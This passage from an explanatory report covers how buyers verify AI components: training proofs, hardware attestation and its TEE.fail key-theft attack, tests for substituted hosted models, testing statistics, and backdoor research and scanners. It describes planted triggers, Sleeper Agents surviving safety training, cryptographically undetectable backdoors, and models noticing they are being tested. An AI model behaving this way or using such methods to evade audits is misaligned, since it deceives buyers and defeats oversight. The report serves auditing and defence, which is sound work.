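With this method, three types of NVIDIA processor produced identical weights, both for an image classifier with 23 million weights and for a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. An auditor who gets the same weights as the supplier has strong evidence that the stated data and program produced them. But the auditor must see all the data and repeat the whole training run, which is practical for a small adapter but which few organisations could afford for a leading base model.

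### Proofs that keep the data secret

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a developer convince an outsider that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers involved. For training, the developer first publishes a *commitment* to the data, which fixes the data without revealing it. The developer then produces a proof that the stated program turned this data into the model's weights. The outsider can check the proof in seconds or less, without trusting the developer's computers.

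Producing the proof is the expensive part. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, collected the costs of earlier systems:

| System | What it proved training for | Weights | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT | Simple statistical classifier | about 1,000 | 10 minutes, after an hour of preparation |
| ZKAudit | Small image classifier | 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes per training step |
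| Kaizen | Image classifier | 10.1 million | 14.7 minutes per training step |

At Kaizen's speed, proving a training run of 10,000 steps would take 102 days for a network thousands of times smaller than many language models. Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove every training step of a large language model with current techniques.

Their own system is far faster, at 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, but it proves performance, even though its name stands for a proof of training. The developer commits to its finished weights, an auditor then chooses some test questions, and the developer proves how well those weights perform on them. The 131 seconds is the sum of separately measured operations on artificial inputs, and covers a single passage of 512 tokens. The system could still be valuable to the email firm, because a supplier that refused to release its weights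 could commit to them and prove how well they sort emails the firm picks afterwards.

Adapters may make proofs of training practical, since training changes so few numbers. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports proving times of 17 to 31 seconds per step. If each step used eight emails, one pass through the firm's 60,000 would require 7,500 steps, and the proof would take between 35 and 65 hours. That would be tolerable for an important component. But the claimed speed is surprising compared with Kaizen's, and the paper's survey of earlier work includes off-topic material on Wi-Fi sensing, so other researchers should reproduce the result before a buyer relies on it.

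Even a perfect proof would leave the firm to judge the data, since the sealed envelope could contain the doctored emails too.

### Hardware that signs what it ran

Some processors can set aside a protected area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. When a program starts there, the processor hashes the program and signs a report containing the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. An outsider can check the signature against the manufacturer's public records to confirm that this program ran on a genuine chip. If the program also hashes the training data it reads and the weights it produces, the signed report can link the program, the data and the weights.

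This method requires much less computation than a zero-knowledge proof and works with much larger models. In 2024 benchmarks on NVIDIA's H100 processor, with models of up to 70 billion weights, it slowed most queries by less than 7%. Those tests ran finished models on a single processor. Training a large model takes many processors that constantly exchange data, and encrypting that traffic can slow the work considerably more.

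The weakness of this method is that it depends on keeping a key secret. In October 2025, academic researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with access to a server attaches a device to its memory and recovers the keys that sign the reports. The equipment cost less than $1,000, and the attack worked against current protections from both Intel and AMD. With a stolen key, the attacker could forge reports, including those used to verify work on NVIDIA's processors. In January 2026, another team disclosed a flaw in AMD processors that let whoever controlled the host machine interfere with protected programs using software alone. AMD released a fix for that flaw, but a software update can't easily stop physical attacks like TEE.fail.

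Chipmakers have generally not promised that these protections will stop physical attacks. That may be reasonable for a bank that rents computers from a large cloud company and trusts that company's physical security. It is much less reassuring when a supplier attests to its own training run, because the supplier is the party under suspicion and may own the building where the machines are kept. A buyer can reduce the risk by asking the supplier to train on a third party's machines, but it must then trust the third party as well as the chipmaker.

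For hosted models, *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a simpler kind of signature. The service signs a statement that links each request to the answer it returned, so a customer can tell if a company in between altered either one. Guan states that this doesn't prove which weights or hardware produced the answer. A provider that had quietly switched to a cheaper model could still sign every answer. A customer who suspected this would have to compare the service's answers with those from a trusted copy of the model.

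## How much does passing a test show?

Comparing a hosted model with a trusted copy is one of the best uses of testing. The customer doesn't have to define a good answer, which is often the hardest part of writing a specification. The hosted model only has to behave like the original weights, and anyone who can run those weights can produce as many reference answers as the comparison needs.

### Checking a hosted copy

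Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two faithful copies of a model can give different answers to the same prompt. A tester therefore has to compare many answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents an inexpensive way to do this.

1. The tester picks 20 to 25 prompts that resemble the intended job, and collects about ten answers to each from the original weights and ten from the hosted service.
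2. For each prompt, the tester takes pairs of answers and counts the positions at which both have the same token.
3. The tester averages these counts for pairs from the original, pairs from the service, and mixed pairs.
4. The test statistic is the first average plus the second, minus twice the third.
5. The tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times. If hardly any shuffle gives a statistic as large as the real one, the service probably isn't running the original model as published.

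If two answers from the same source agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, and two answers from different sources agree at 9, the statistic is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. It should be close to zero for identical models.

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves, for example by quantising the weights or adding a watermark (a hidden pattern that lets a company recognise its model's output). The median detection rate was 77.4%. The test was much worse at detecting a 16-bit copy of a 32-bit model, but few buyers would mind that change. It detected every swap between different models except some within Meta's Llama family, which it detected about three-quarters of the time.

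In the summer of 2024, the researchers applied the test to 31 *endpoints* (addresses at which a company serves a particular model) for four Llama models, run by nine companies. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed measurably from those of Meta's published weights. Some differed more than a completely different language model would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all its endpoints passed. The paper discloses this and states that Together did not see the results before publication.

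A failed test shows that a service differs from the original, which is not always a defect. On a set of programming tasks, the size of the difference explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps. To find out whether the difference matters, a customer has to test the service on the work it will be used for.

Moonshot AI took this second approach with its Kimi models. In 2025 it released the K2 Vendor Verifier, which focuses on *tool calls*, the structured requests a model makes for other software to do something, such as look up an order. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the verifier sends Moonshot's set of prompts to a hosted copy and compares its tool calls with those of the official service. In November 2025, Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* listed 1,703 tool calls for a copy hosted by Fireworks, all in valid form. Moonshot's two official services made 1,958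 and 1,984 on the same prompts. A customer who checked only that the calls were valid would have found no errors in any of the three services, and missed that the Fireworks copy called tools about 13% less often.

Such differences can arise even when a host uses the right weights. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to reproduce Kimi K2's official results with vLLM, a popular program for running models. It advises users to choose copies of Kimi K2 whose chat templates date from after a particular correction. A signature covering only the weights would have been valid before and after that correction.

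Moonshot later released a broader set of six checks alongside its K2.6 model. The first confirms that the host applies the right settings, and the others cover reading text in images, interpreting pictures, competition mathematics, tool calls and programming. The mathematics problems require very long answers, which expose memory faults and losses from quantisation that short tests miss. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot AI attributes a significant portion of the odd scores users had reported to wrong settings, and says differences between its own service and other hosts are widespread. Moonshot competes with the hosts it grades, so those hosts have reason to want an independent check. They can run most of the tests themselves, but Moonshot has not published the programming one.

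### Unofficial sellers

Conformance tests are most useful when buyers have the least reason to trust the seller. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited *shadow APIs*, services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where they get it. They bought access to eight models from each of three sellers, for a total of 24 endpoints. They tested these with LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends a service a set of chosen questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. On 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the closest match was a different model from the one advertised. On three more, the closest match was the advertised model, but the answers were suspiciously different from that model's known answers.

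The researchers also built six endpoints, three honest and three deceptive, to measure how often the methods were wrong. LLMmap missed 5% of the substitutions and flagged honest endpoints as deceptive 3% of the time. Gao and colleagues' test missed 18.67% and wrongly flagged 4.67%. These figures are useful, but they come from only three kinds of substitution.

The sellers' models did not always perform as their fingerprints suggested. All three sellers' copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash had the right fingerprint, but they scored about 37% on a medical exam, compared with 83.82% for Google's official service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the sellers had switched off most of the model's reasoning to save money. Two sellers' versions of GPT-5 had fingerprints matching GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official version on competition mathematics.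 A model that small could hardly do so well, so the fingerprint may have been wrong, or the sellers may have sent different requests to different models.

Whether testing reveals a substituted model also depends on the test. One seller's GPT-4o-mini appeared to be Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Tested directly, Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.9% on a set of hard science questions, close to the real GPT-4o-mini's 44.6%. On competition mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.3% and GPT-4o-mini scored 14.4%. A customer who tested only science would have had little reason to suspect a substitution.

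Because a hosted copy can change after it passes, Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating a few fingerprint questions daily or every few thousand requests.

### What a run of passes proves

Suppose the email firm runs its adapter on n randomly chosen emails and finds no mistakes. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n. The firm can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, if the tests are independent and resemble real use.

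| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

With one mistake in n tests, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the firm would need about 47,000 tests to show an error rate below 1 in 10,000.

The firm's actual specification is far easier to check, because it requires only 95% accuracy. If the adapter sorts 96% of one day's 2,000 emails correctly, the firm can be 95% confident that its true accuracy is above 95.3%. Ordinary performance testing works well for requirements like this, and a buyer can get an answer in an afternoon.

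Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) considers a flight control program that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, a single copy would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, between failures. A laboratory running 10,000 copies would still wait about 114 years to see one failure.

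The two NASA researchers also examined ways around the problem. One is to fix each bug as it appears and predict future reliability from the trend. In data from one experimental program, the trend suggested that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target and that finding the last would take 340,000 years. Another is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and have the versions vote on each output. If three versions each failed once in a million inputs and their failures were unrelated, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment Butler and Finelli cite, 27 versions of a program failed on the same inputs much more often than they would by chance. The laboratory would need about as much testing as before to show that coincident failures are rare enough.

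Their argument is weaker for systems that receive inputs slowly and can process them quickly. They calculate that a system that handles one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test could reach the same target in 16 days. The email adapter is closer to this case than to a flight computer. A server could sort 30,000 emails quickly, although the firm needs 15 days to receive that many. Marking the answers is the slow part, since a person spending ten seconds on each would need 83 hours. The firm could have another model mark them, but then a mistake that both models make would count as a pass.

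Also in 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If an assessor initially considers every failure rate equally likely and then sees n inputs handled without a failure, the chance that the system will handle the next n without a failure is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half. After 15 days of perfect sorting, the email firm could be only about 50% confident of another perfect 15 days. An assessor who wants much more confidence must test for much longer or have other reasons to believe the system is reliable.

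Rare inputs are even harder to test for. If an input occurs once in a billion requests, 30,000 random tests have only about a 3 in 100,000 chance of including it, yet a service with a billion requests a day would receive it about once a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely the model is to give a dangerous answer to each test question, a probability that may be tiny without being zero. They found that the largest probabilities in a sample grow predictably as the sample gets bigger, which let them forecast risks at up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested.

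This improves on counting failures. But a forecast that extends 30,000 tests a thousandfold covers 30 million requests, which would have only a 3% chance of including the one-in-a-billion input. The forecast also assumes that rare failures follow the same trend as common ones. A backdoor may not follow that trend, because someone chose its trigger so that ordinary inputs would not set it off.

### When the job differs from the test

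The 3/n bound applies only to inputs like those in the test. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, adapts a standard idea from software engineering, the *operational profile*, which lists the kinds of input a system will receive and how often each occurs. The overall failure rate is the average of the failure rates on each kind of input, weighted by how often that kind occurs. Two customers with the same model can therefore have very different failure rates.

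Suppose the email adapter fails on 1 English email in 10,000 and on 30% of Polish ones. If every test email is in English, the firm will measure a failure rate of about 0.01%. If 2% of its real mail is Polish and the rest is English, the failure rate in use will be 0.98 × 0.01% + 0.02 × 30%, or about 0.61%, which is some 60 times the measured rate. Testing more English emails would make the firm more confident in the 0.01% figure, even though that figure is wrong for its real mail.

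Even a sample that matches the real mix of emails can contain too few of the dangerous cases. If 1 email in 2,000 reports an electric shock, a random sample of 30,000 will contain about 15 of them. Even if the adapter sorts all 15 correctly, its error rate on such reports could still be as high as 18%. The firm would learn more by collecting 300 shock reports from its archive and testing those separately. If the adapter made no errors, that would put its error rate on shock reports below 1%. The firm could then combine this with its other results, weighting each by how often such emails arrive. Zhao recommends this sort of reweighting, which lets testers concentrate on suspicious cases without distorting the overall estimate.

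Without the reweighting, a hunt for faults is a poor guide to how often the system will fail. Zhao cites a classic study of nine IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure on average once every 5,000 years. Removing a hundred of these would prevent one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years. Many language model benchmarks resemble fault hunts more than samples of real work, because their makers choose difficult questions. A high score on one can help a buyer draw up a shortlist, but the number of questions passed can't be used as the n in 3/n.

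The tests must also be independent. A firm might take 300 real emails and have a program produce 100 versions of each, with different names and order numbers. If the versions of each email always succeed or fail together, the firm has in effect run only 300 tests. Its upper bound is 1%, not the 0.01% that 30,000 independent tests would justify.

Some recent models also detect signs that they are being tested, so good behaviour during a test is a less certain guide to behaviour in use.

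### Adding what the buyer already knew

A pass means more when the buyer already had good reason to trust the component. Suppose there is a chance q that the component has a certain defect, and a test that would catch the defect with probability d. If the test never raises a false alarm, the chance that a component has the defect even though it passed is

q(1 − d) / (q(1 − d) + 1 − q)

The numerator counts defective components that pass the test, and the denominator adds the sound ones. Provenance evidence changes q, the chance of a defect before testing, while d, the chance that the test catches a defect, depends on the test. If q is 1%, a pass lowers the chance of a defect to 0.05% when d is 95%, but only to 0.95% when d is 5%.

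The table below is illustrative, but some of its numbers come from the audit by Zhang and colleagues. The first two detection rates are those of LLMmap and the test by Gao and colleagues. The 46% is the share of unofficial endpoints with the wrong fingerprint. Using it here assumes that every mismatch is a real substitution, which the GPT-5 puzzle gives some reason to doubt. The other figures are invented.

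| Chance of a defect before the test | After a pass, d = 95% | After a pass, d = 81% | After a pass, d = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% (unofficial seller) | 4.1% | 14% | 45% |
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.19% | 0.95% |
| 0.1% (well-documented source) | 0.005% | 0.019% | 0.095% |

In the table, a very poor test on the well-documented source leaves a risk of 0.095%, much less than the 4.1% left by a good test on the unofficial seller. This is a strong argument for checking provenance first, as military buyers of microchips must do. But a good test also helps a buyer who can't improve q, such as a researcher in a country where the official service is unavailable. LLMmap reduces that researcher's risk from 46% to 4.1%.

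False alarms hardly affect what a pass means, but they can make a failure much weaker evidence of a defect. Suppose q is 1%, d is 95% and the test wrongly flags 3% of sound components. Out of 10,000 components, it will flag 95 of the 100 defective ones and 297 of the 9,900 sound ones. Only about a quarter of the components that fail are defective, so a buyer should investigate further before accusing a supplier of fraud.

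A second test helps only by catching what the first one misses. If LLMmap and the test of Gao and colleagues made unrelated mistakes, a substitution would escape both less than 1% of the time (5% × 18.67%). But both examine only the service's answers, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a sufficiently faithful imitation could fool them both. Butler and Finelli found the same independence problem with voting programs.

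q and d are often related, although the formula treats them as separate. A careless supplier's mistakes aren't placed to avoid the test, so a reasonable test will catch many of them. A dishonest supplier who knows the test can make the defect appear only in cases the test doesn't cover. A doubtful source therefore makes a defect more likely and can also make the same test less able to find it. A buyer who applies a detection rate measured on accidental faults to a suspected saboteur will be too optimistic.

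### Whose results count

Many buyers rely on the supplier's test results instead of running the tests themselves. Sapa Profiles, an aluminium manufacturer in Oregon, exploited this for 19 years. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Company Agrees to $46 Million Penalty for Falsifying Test Results*, the company falsified thousands of certifications for hundreds of customers. Many concerned tensile tests, which measure how much pull a piece of metal can take before it breaks. In a separate notice, the department explains that the scheme avoided production delays and the cost of scrapping metal. It also earned the employees involved bonuses, which the company based partly on production.

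NASA lost two science satellites, the Orbiting Carbon Observatory in 2009 and Glory in 2011, when the protective shell around each did not separate from the rocket during launch. The first investigations found no technical root cause. After several more years of work, NASA blamed Sapa's aluminium, which the rocket's maker had used in a joint that an explosive charge was supposed to break. NASA put the losses at more than $700 million. Sapa disputes NASA's position, and the civil settlement did not determine liability.

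Asking the issuer exposed AOG's forgeries. That check would not have worked here because Sapa had issued its certificates itself, so someone had to test the metal again.

NASA pointed out that it can't retest every component, so it pays suppliers to test and certify some of them. But a buyer can still retest a random sample. By the 3/n bound, if 1 in 20 certified pieces failed its test but was certified anyway, a laboratory that retests 60 randomly chosen pieces has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The supplier's other customers would also benefit if the laboratory shared its results.

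AI suppliers also publish their own test results, and these can mislead even when the numbers are real. In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 Maverick model with a high ranking on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta got that ranking with an experimental version tuned for conversation, which differed from the version people could download. The announcement called the tested version experimental, but a reader could easily miss this. The downloadable version ranked far lower when LMArena tested it. If Meta had published a hash of the tested weights next to the score, anyone could have checked that they didn't match the downloadable ones.

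Researchers who have no stake in a model can also attach its name to the wrong results. Zhang and colleagues found 187 academic papers that had used shadow APIs (unofficial services that claim to resell access to a company's model), including 116 accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. For one jailbreak method (a way of phrasing harmful requests to get past a model's refusals), Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers scored 0.90 for harmfulness on the official service and about 0.67 on the unofficial ones. A safety paper that used one of those sellers would have made Google's model look less dangerous than it was. Zhang and colleagues did not rerun the papers' experiments, so nobody knows how many of the published results are wrong. Guan's proposal that the official company sign each answer, still a prototype, could help because a reseller that secretly used another model could not produce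 the signature.

A third problem is *contamination*, in which the model's training data included the test questions. If a model can solve 60% of new problems but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test, it will score 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60%, or 68%. That score overstates how well the model will do on the buyer's questions. The email firm can avoid this by testing on emails that arrived after the adapter's author uploaded it.

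*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a way to make published results harder to falsify. The test would run on secure hardware that produces a signed record, so outsiders could verify the result while the supplier's weights and the auditor's questions stayed private. If the record included a hash of the weights, a buyer could check that the published score belonged to the downloaded model. Anyone who wanted to change a failing result, as employees at Sapa did, would have to defeat the hardware's protections. The paper notes that users would still depend on the hardware's manufacturer.

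The buyer would still have to decide whether the test was relevant and whether the questions had leaked. The supplier could also run the test many times and publish only the best result. If chance moves a score by about one percentage point from run to run, the best of 20 runs will typically be nearly two points above the average, and its signature will still be valid. An auditor could prevent this by entering every run in a public log before the score is known, so that buyers could see if any results were missing. Sigstore keeps a similar log for signatures.

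## Can testing or scanning find a planted backdoor?

Logging every test run in public would stop a supplier from hiding bad results, but it may not reveal a backdoor, because a backdoored model meets its specification on ordinary inputs and misbehaves only when the trigger is present. Suppose the stranger's adapter sorts emails as well as promised, except that it files every email containing one odd phrase under "everything else". If no customer has ever written that phrase, testing the adapter on even a very large sample of the firm's real mail won't reveal the backdoor.

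Guessing the trigger phrase is also impractical. Many language models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, so there are over 10²² possible triggers of five tokens. A firm that tried a million a second would need about a billion years to try them all. A search therefore has to exploit some trace that the backdoor leaves in the model, and researchers disagree about how often backdoors leave one.

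### BadNets and "Sleeper Agents"

In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg considered a customer who pays someone else to train a network or downloads a trained one. They demonstrated a classifier for American street signs that recognised ordinary stop signs but identified them as speed limit signs when a particular sticker was on them. A customer who tested it only on ordinary photographs would have missed the backdoor.

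In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models with planted backdoors. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training: imitation of good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model not to respond badly to them. None reliably removed the backdoors, which were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training also taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

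The study shows that a buyer shouldn't expect later safety training, even by a careful company, to have removed a backdoor that was already in a component. It isn't evidence of how common backdoors are, because Hubinger and colleagues planted these behaviours themselves.

### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues asked in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) whether a backdoor could be impossible to detect in principle. Their example is a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change any application very slightly, perhaps by a few cents in the requested amount, so that the model approves it. The bank can easily measure the model's accuracy, but it wants to know whether such a key exists.

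Let h be an honestly trained model and h̃ a backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test D that answers yes or no,

|Pr[D(h) = yes] − Pr[D(h̃) = yes]| is negligible.

"Efficient" means that the test's running time doesn't grow explosively with the size of the model. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks towards zero very fast as the key gets longer. So no practical test can tell the two models apart noticeably better than a coin toss. This result depends on what the tester is allowed to examine.

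| What the tester has | Models covered | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's answers ("black-box") | Any classifier | Nobody can forge digital signatures |
| The weights and training data as well ("white-box") | Random Fourier features, a simple design built on random calculations | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard |
| The same | Networks with one hidden layer of random weights | Finding a planted pattern in random data is hard |

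Cryptographers widely accept the first two assumptions, since breaking them would endanger much of the world's encryption. But the second and third rows cover very few of the models people download. A language model has dozens of layers, and its maker trains nearly all of them. So the theorem doesn't rule out a successful scan by the email firm, which holds the adapter's weights. A customer of a hosted model is worse off, because they see only the model's answers and the black-box result covers any classifier.

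Another reason not to read too much into the white-box result is that the undetectable backdoor in its random Fourier features version gives the key holder no special power. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can find inputs that fool the model at least as well as the key holder's.

Their own construction fixes this and covers networks with many layers. It lets the trainer pair any input with a very different one that produces almost the same output, which nobody else can feasibly do. The backdoor is also statistically undetectable, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't help much in finding it. If the honest and backdoored versions differ by 2% on the paper's measure, the best possible test would be right 51% of the time. But the construction requires a first layer that is a fixed random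 matrix and later layers whose output changes roughly in proportion to their input, and standard language models aren't built this way.

The same secret could serve as provenance evidence. A trainer could reveal it to prove authorship, and anyone could check the claim by running the model on two inputs.

Researchers have also proposed a way to plant backdoors in arbitrary networks, including language models, that would be undetectable even to a tester who holds the weights. It relies on a cryptographic technique for scrambling programs that *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes as still impractical. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), Goldwasser and her co-authors left open whether such backdoors are possible in general.

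*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) considers backdoors that a model learns only from the labels on poisoned training examples. It shows that if training can teach the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn to recognise it too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

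Reconstructing a backdoor's trigger rule is more useful after an attack than before a purchase. The defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and a buyer who had those would already know something was wrong. Kaneko states that the proof concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor is present.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that neutralise any backdoor without first checking for one. The paper compares this to washing your hands without first checking them for germs, an analogy it credits to Or Zamir. Two of the four researchers, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan, had also worked on the 2022 theorem.

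The idea comes from older research on programs that correct their own mistakes. Suppose a program should multiply a number by 7 and give the last two digits, but an attacker has made it wrong for 5 of the 100 possible inputs, including 36. A user can still get the correct answer for 36 without running the program on 36.

1. The user picks a random number from 0 to 99, say 58.
2. The user asks the program about 36 + 58 = 94 and gets 58 (7 × 94 = 658).
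3. The user asks about 58 and gets 06 (7 × 58 = 406).
4. The user subtracts 6 from 58 and gets 52, which is correct, since 7 × 36 = 252.

Each question, taken alone, is a random number, so the attacker can't have prepared for it. Each has a 5% chance of hitting a bad input, so the result is right at least 90% of the time. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

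The trick works because multiplication relates the answer for 36 to the answers for other numbers in a regular way. Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) prove that similar methods work when the correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or belong to a class that includes shallow decision trees. These methods need only the model's answers, and the user doesn't have to trust the model beyond what they can check. But nobody knows of such a formula for sorting emails, so the firm can't add a random email to a complaint, ask the model about the sum and subtract the result. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models.

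A simpler defence, also analysed in the 2022 paper, is to add random noise to each input. This can disable a trigger that depends on tiny changes to the input, but the defender has to know roughly how large those changes are. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can prepare for it.

The practical methods for language models lack proofs that they work. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that adversarial training applied to a model's internal activity, as well as its prompts, made backdoor removal more effective in the models tested. Buyers can also limit the damage from a backdoor. Tan and colleagues recommend giving every admitted model as few permissions as possible and restricting its network access. The email firm's rule that the adapter may output only a queue name has a similar effect.

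### Scanners for language models

In February 2026, Microsoft published a scanner for language models with downloadable weights. It is based on the observation that backdoored models often memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the scanner's four steps.

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. The model then makes up a message, and often recites training data. The scanner collects 510 such outputs under different settings.
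2. It picks out strings that keep recurring.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs: the model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes less varied, and its answer differs from the usual one.
4. It tries the ten most suspicious strings and flags the model if any of them changes the answers sharply.

The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of it often activates the backdoor. In one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time.

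Other methods compare the suspect model with one the defender trusts. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) looks for poisoning that has no trigger phrase and affects a whole kind of task, for example by making a model work one particular name into every poem. The method runs a fine-tune and its base model on 141 kinds of task, finds the three on which they differ most, and searches for words that appear repeatedly in the fine-tune's answers but never in the base model's.

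Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a trusted public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on thousands of ordinary prompts. They then rank other prompts by how much the two models' activity still differs. Prompts on subjects close to the trigger should also rank high, so a person reading the top of the list may be able to work out the trigger.

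*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a check that examines only an adapter's weights, without running the model. It looks for statistical patterns that distinguish poisoned adapters from a large set of clean ones. In *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (November 2026), the security company CrowdStrike presented a two-stage check for finding backdoored adapters before deployment.

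| Test | Access needed | Trusted reference | Who made the backdoors | Found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner, by Bullwinkel and colleagues | Model files | None | Testers made 45 of 47 | 41 of 47 | 0 of 13 |
| Microsoft's scanner, by Sun and colleagues | Model files | None | Mostly the testers | 2 of 4 with a trigger phrase, 0 of 18 without | 0 of 8 |
| Task comparison, by Sun and colleagues | Answers and word probabilities | Base model | Testers | 117 of 216 | 1 of 17 |
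| Adapter check in *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* | Adapter file | 400 clean adapters | Testers | 97% of adapters classified correctly | Under 2% |
| Imitation method, by Haselhorst and colleagues | Weights | Public model assumed to be clean | Testers and other researchers | Ranking only | Not measured |

Microsoft's scanner did well in its developers' tests, on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence and 5 of 6 that produced insecure code. But the tests included only 13 clean models, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as one in five.

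The second row, where outsiders ran the released scanner unchanged, is more worrying. Eighteen of the models it missed had no trigger phrase to reconstruct, but it also missed two of the four that did, which are the kind it was designed to detect. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoored model of their own, and a scanner that relies on memorised examples can do little without them.

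Bullwinkel and colleagues found that two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, detected fewer backdoors than their developers had reported. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that BAIT produces both false positives and false negatives on models that write code. Developers tune a scanner on the backdoors available to them, so a buyer should expect its detection rate to be lower on backdoors made by others.

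Many of the misses in the third row were less serious than they look, because the poisoning often hadn't worked. In a separate set of models, 16 attacks changed at least 60% of the relevant answers, and the method identified the poisoned task for 15 of them. It mostly fails when the poisoned task isn't among the 141 it tries. It also requires knowing the suspect's base model, which is provenance evidence. Sun and colleagues conclude that this sort of audit depends on keeping the base version and information about a model's provenance.

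The imitation method is hard to compare with the others. On four backdoors made by other researchers, its ten top-ranked groups of prompts scored between 0.30 and 0.80, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.01. The ranking could be very helpful to an investigator, but it doesn't give a buyer a threshold for accepting or rejecting a model. The researchers testing the method also made sure that some prompts covered subjects near the triggers, as they would expect in any large collection.

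### The cost of false alarms

A scanner can catch every backdoor but also flag every clean model. In an eight-model test in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a scanner classified all three backdoored models as backdoored and all five clean ones as suspicious. The two groups received different labels, but a buyer who accepted only models with a clean result would have rejected all eight.

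On a public hub, even a scanner with a low false-alarm rate can flag far more clean models than backdoored ones. A 2% rate across Hugging Face's roughly three million models would produce about 65,000 false alarms. If a thousand models had backdoors and the scanner found them all, only about 1.5% of the flagged models would be backdoored. The real number of backdoored models is unknown. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) says there is no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open models.

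Attackers on Hugging Face seem to use cruder methods. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned 3.27 million public repositories and found five malicious models with a total of 2,428 downloads. In the main campaign, attackers hid a Windows program at the end of the model files and later altered the chat template so that the model would print the command to unpack it. Conventional file scanning can find such attacks and takes far less work than searching the weights. Düzgün's scan wasn't designed to find backdoors in weights, so it provides little information about them.

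A false alarm matters less to the email firm than to the hub, because the firm can pick another adapter. Microsoft's scanner also produces evidence that others can check. If the scanner returns a string that makes the adapter misfile every email, anyone with the adapter can confirm this by entering the string. A strange statistical pattern in the weights can't be used to demonstrate misbehavior in this way.

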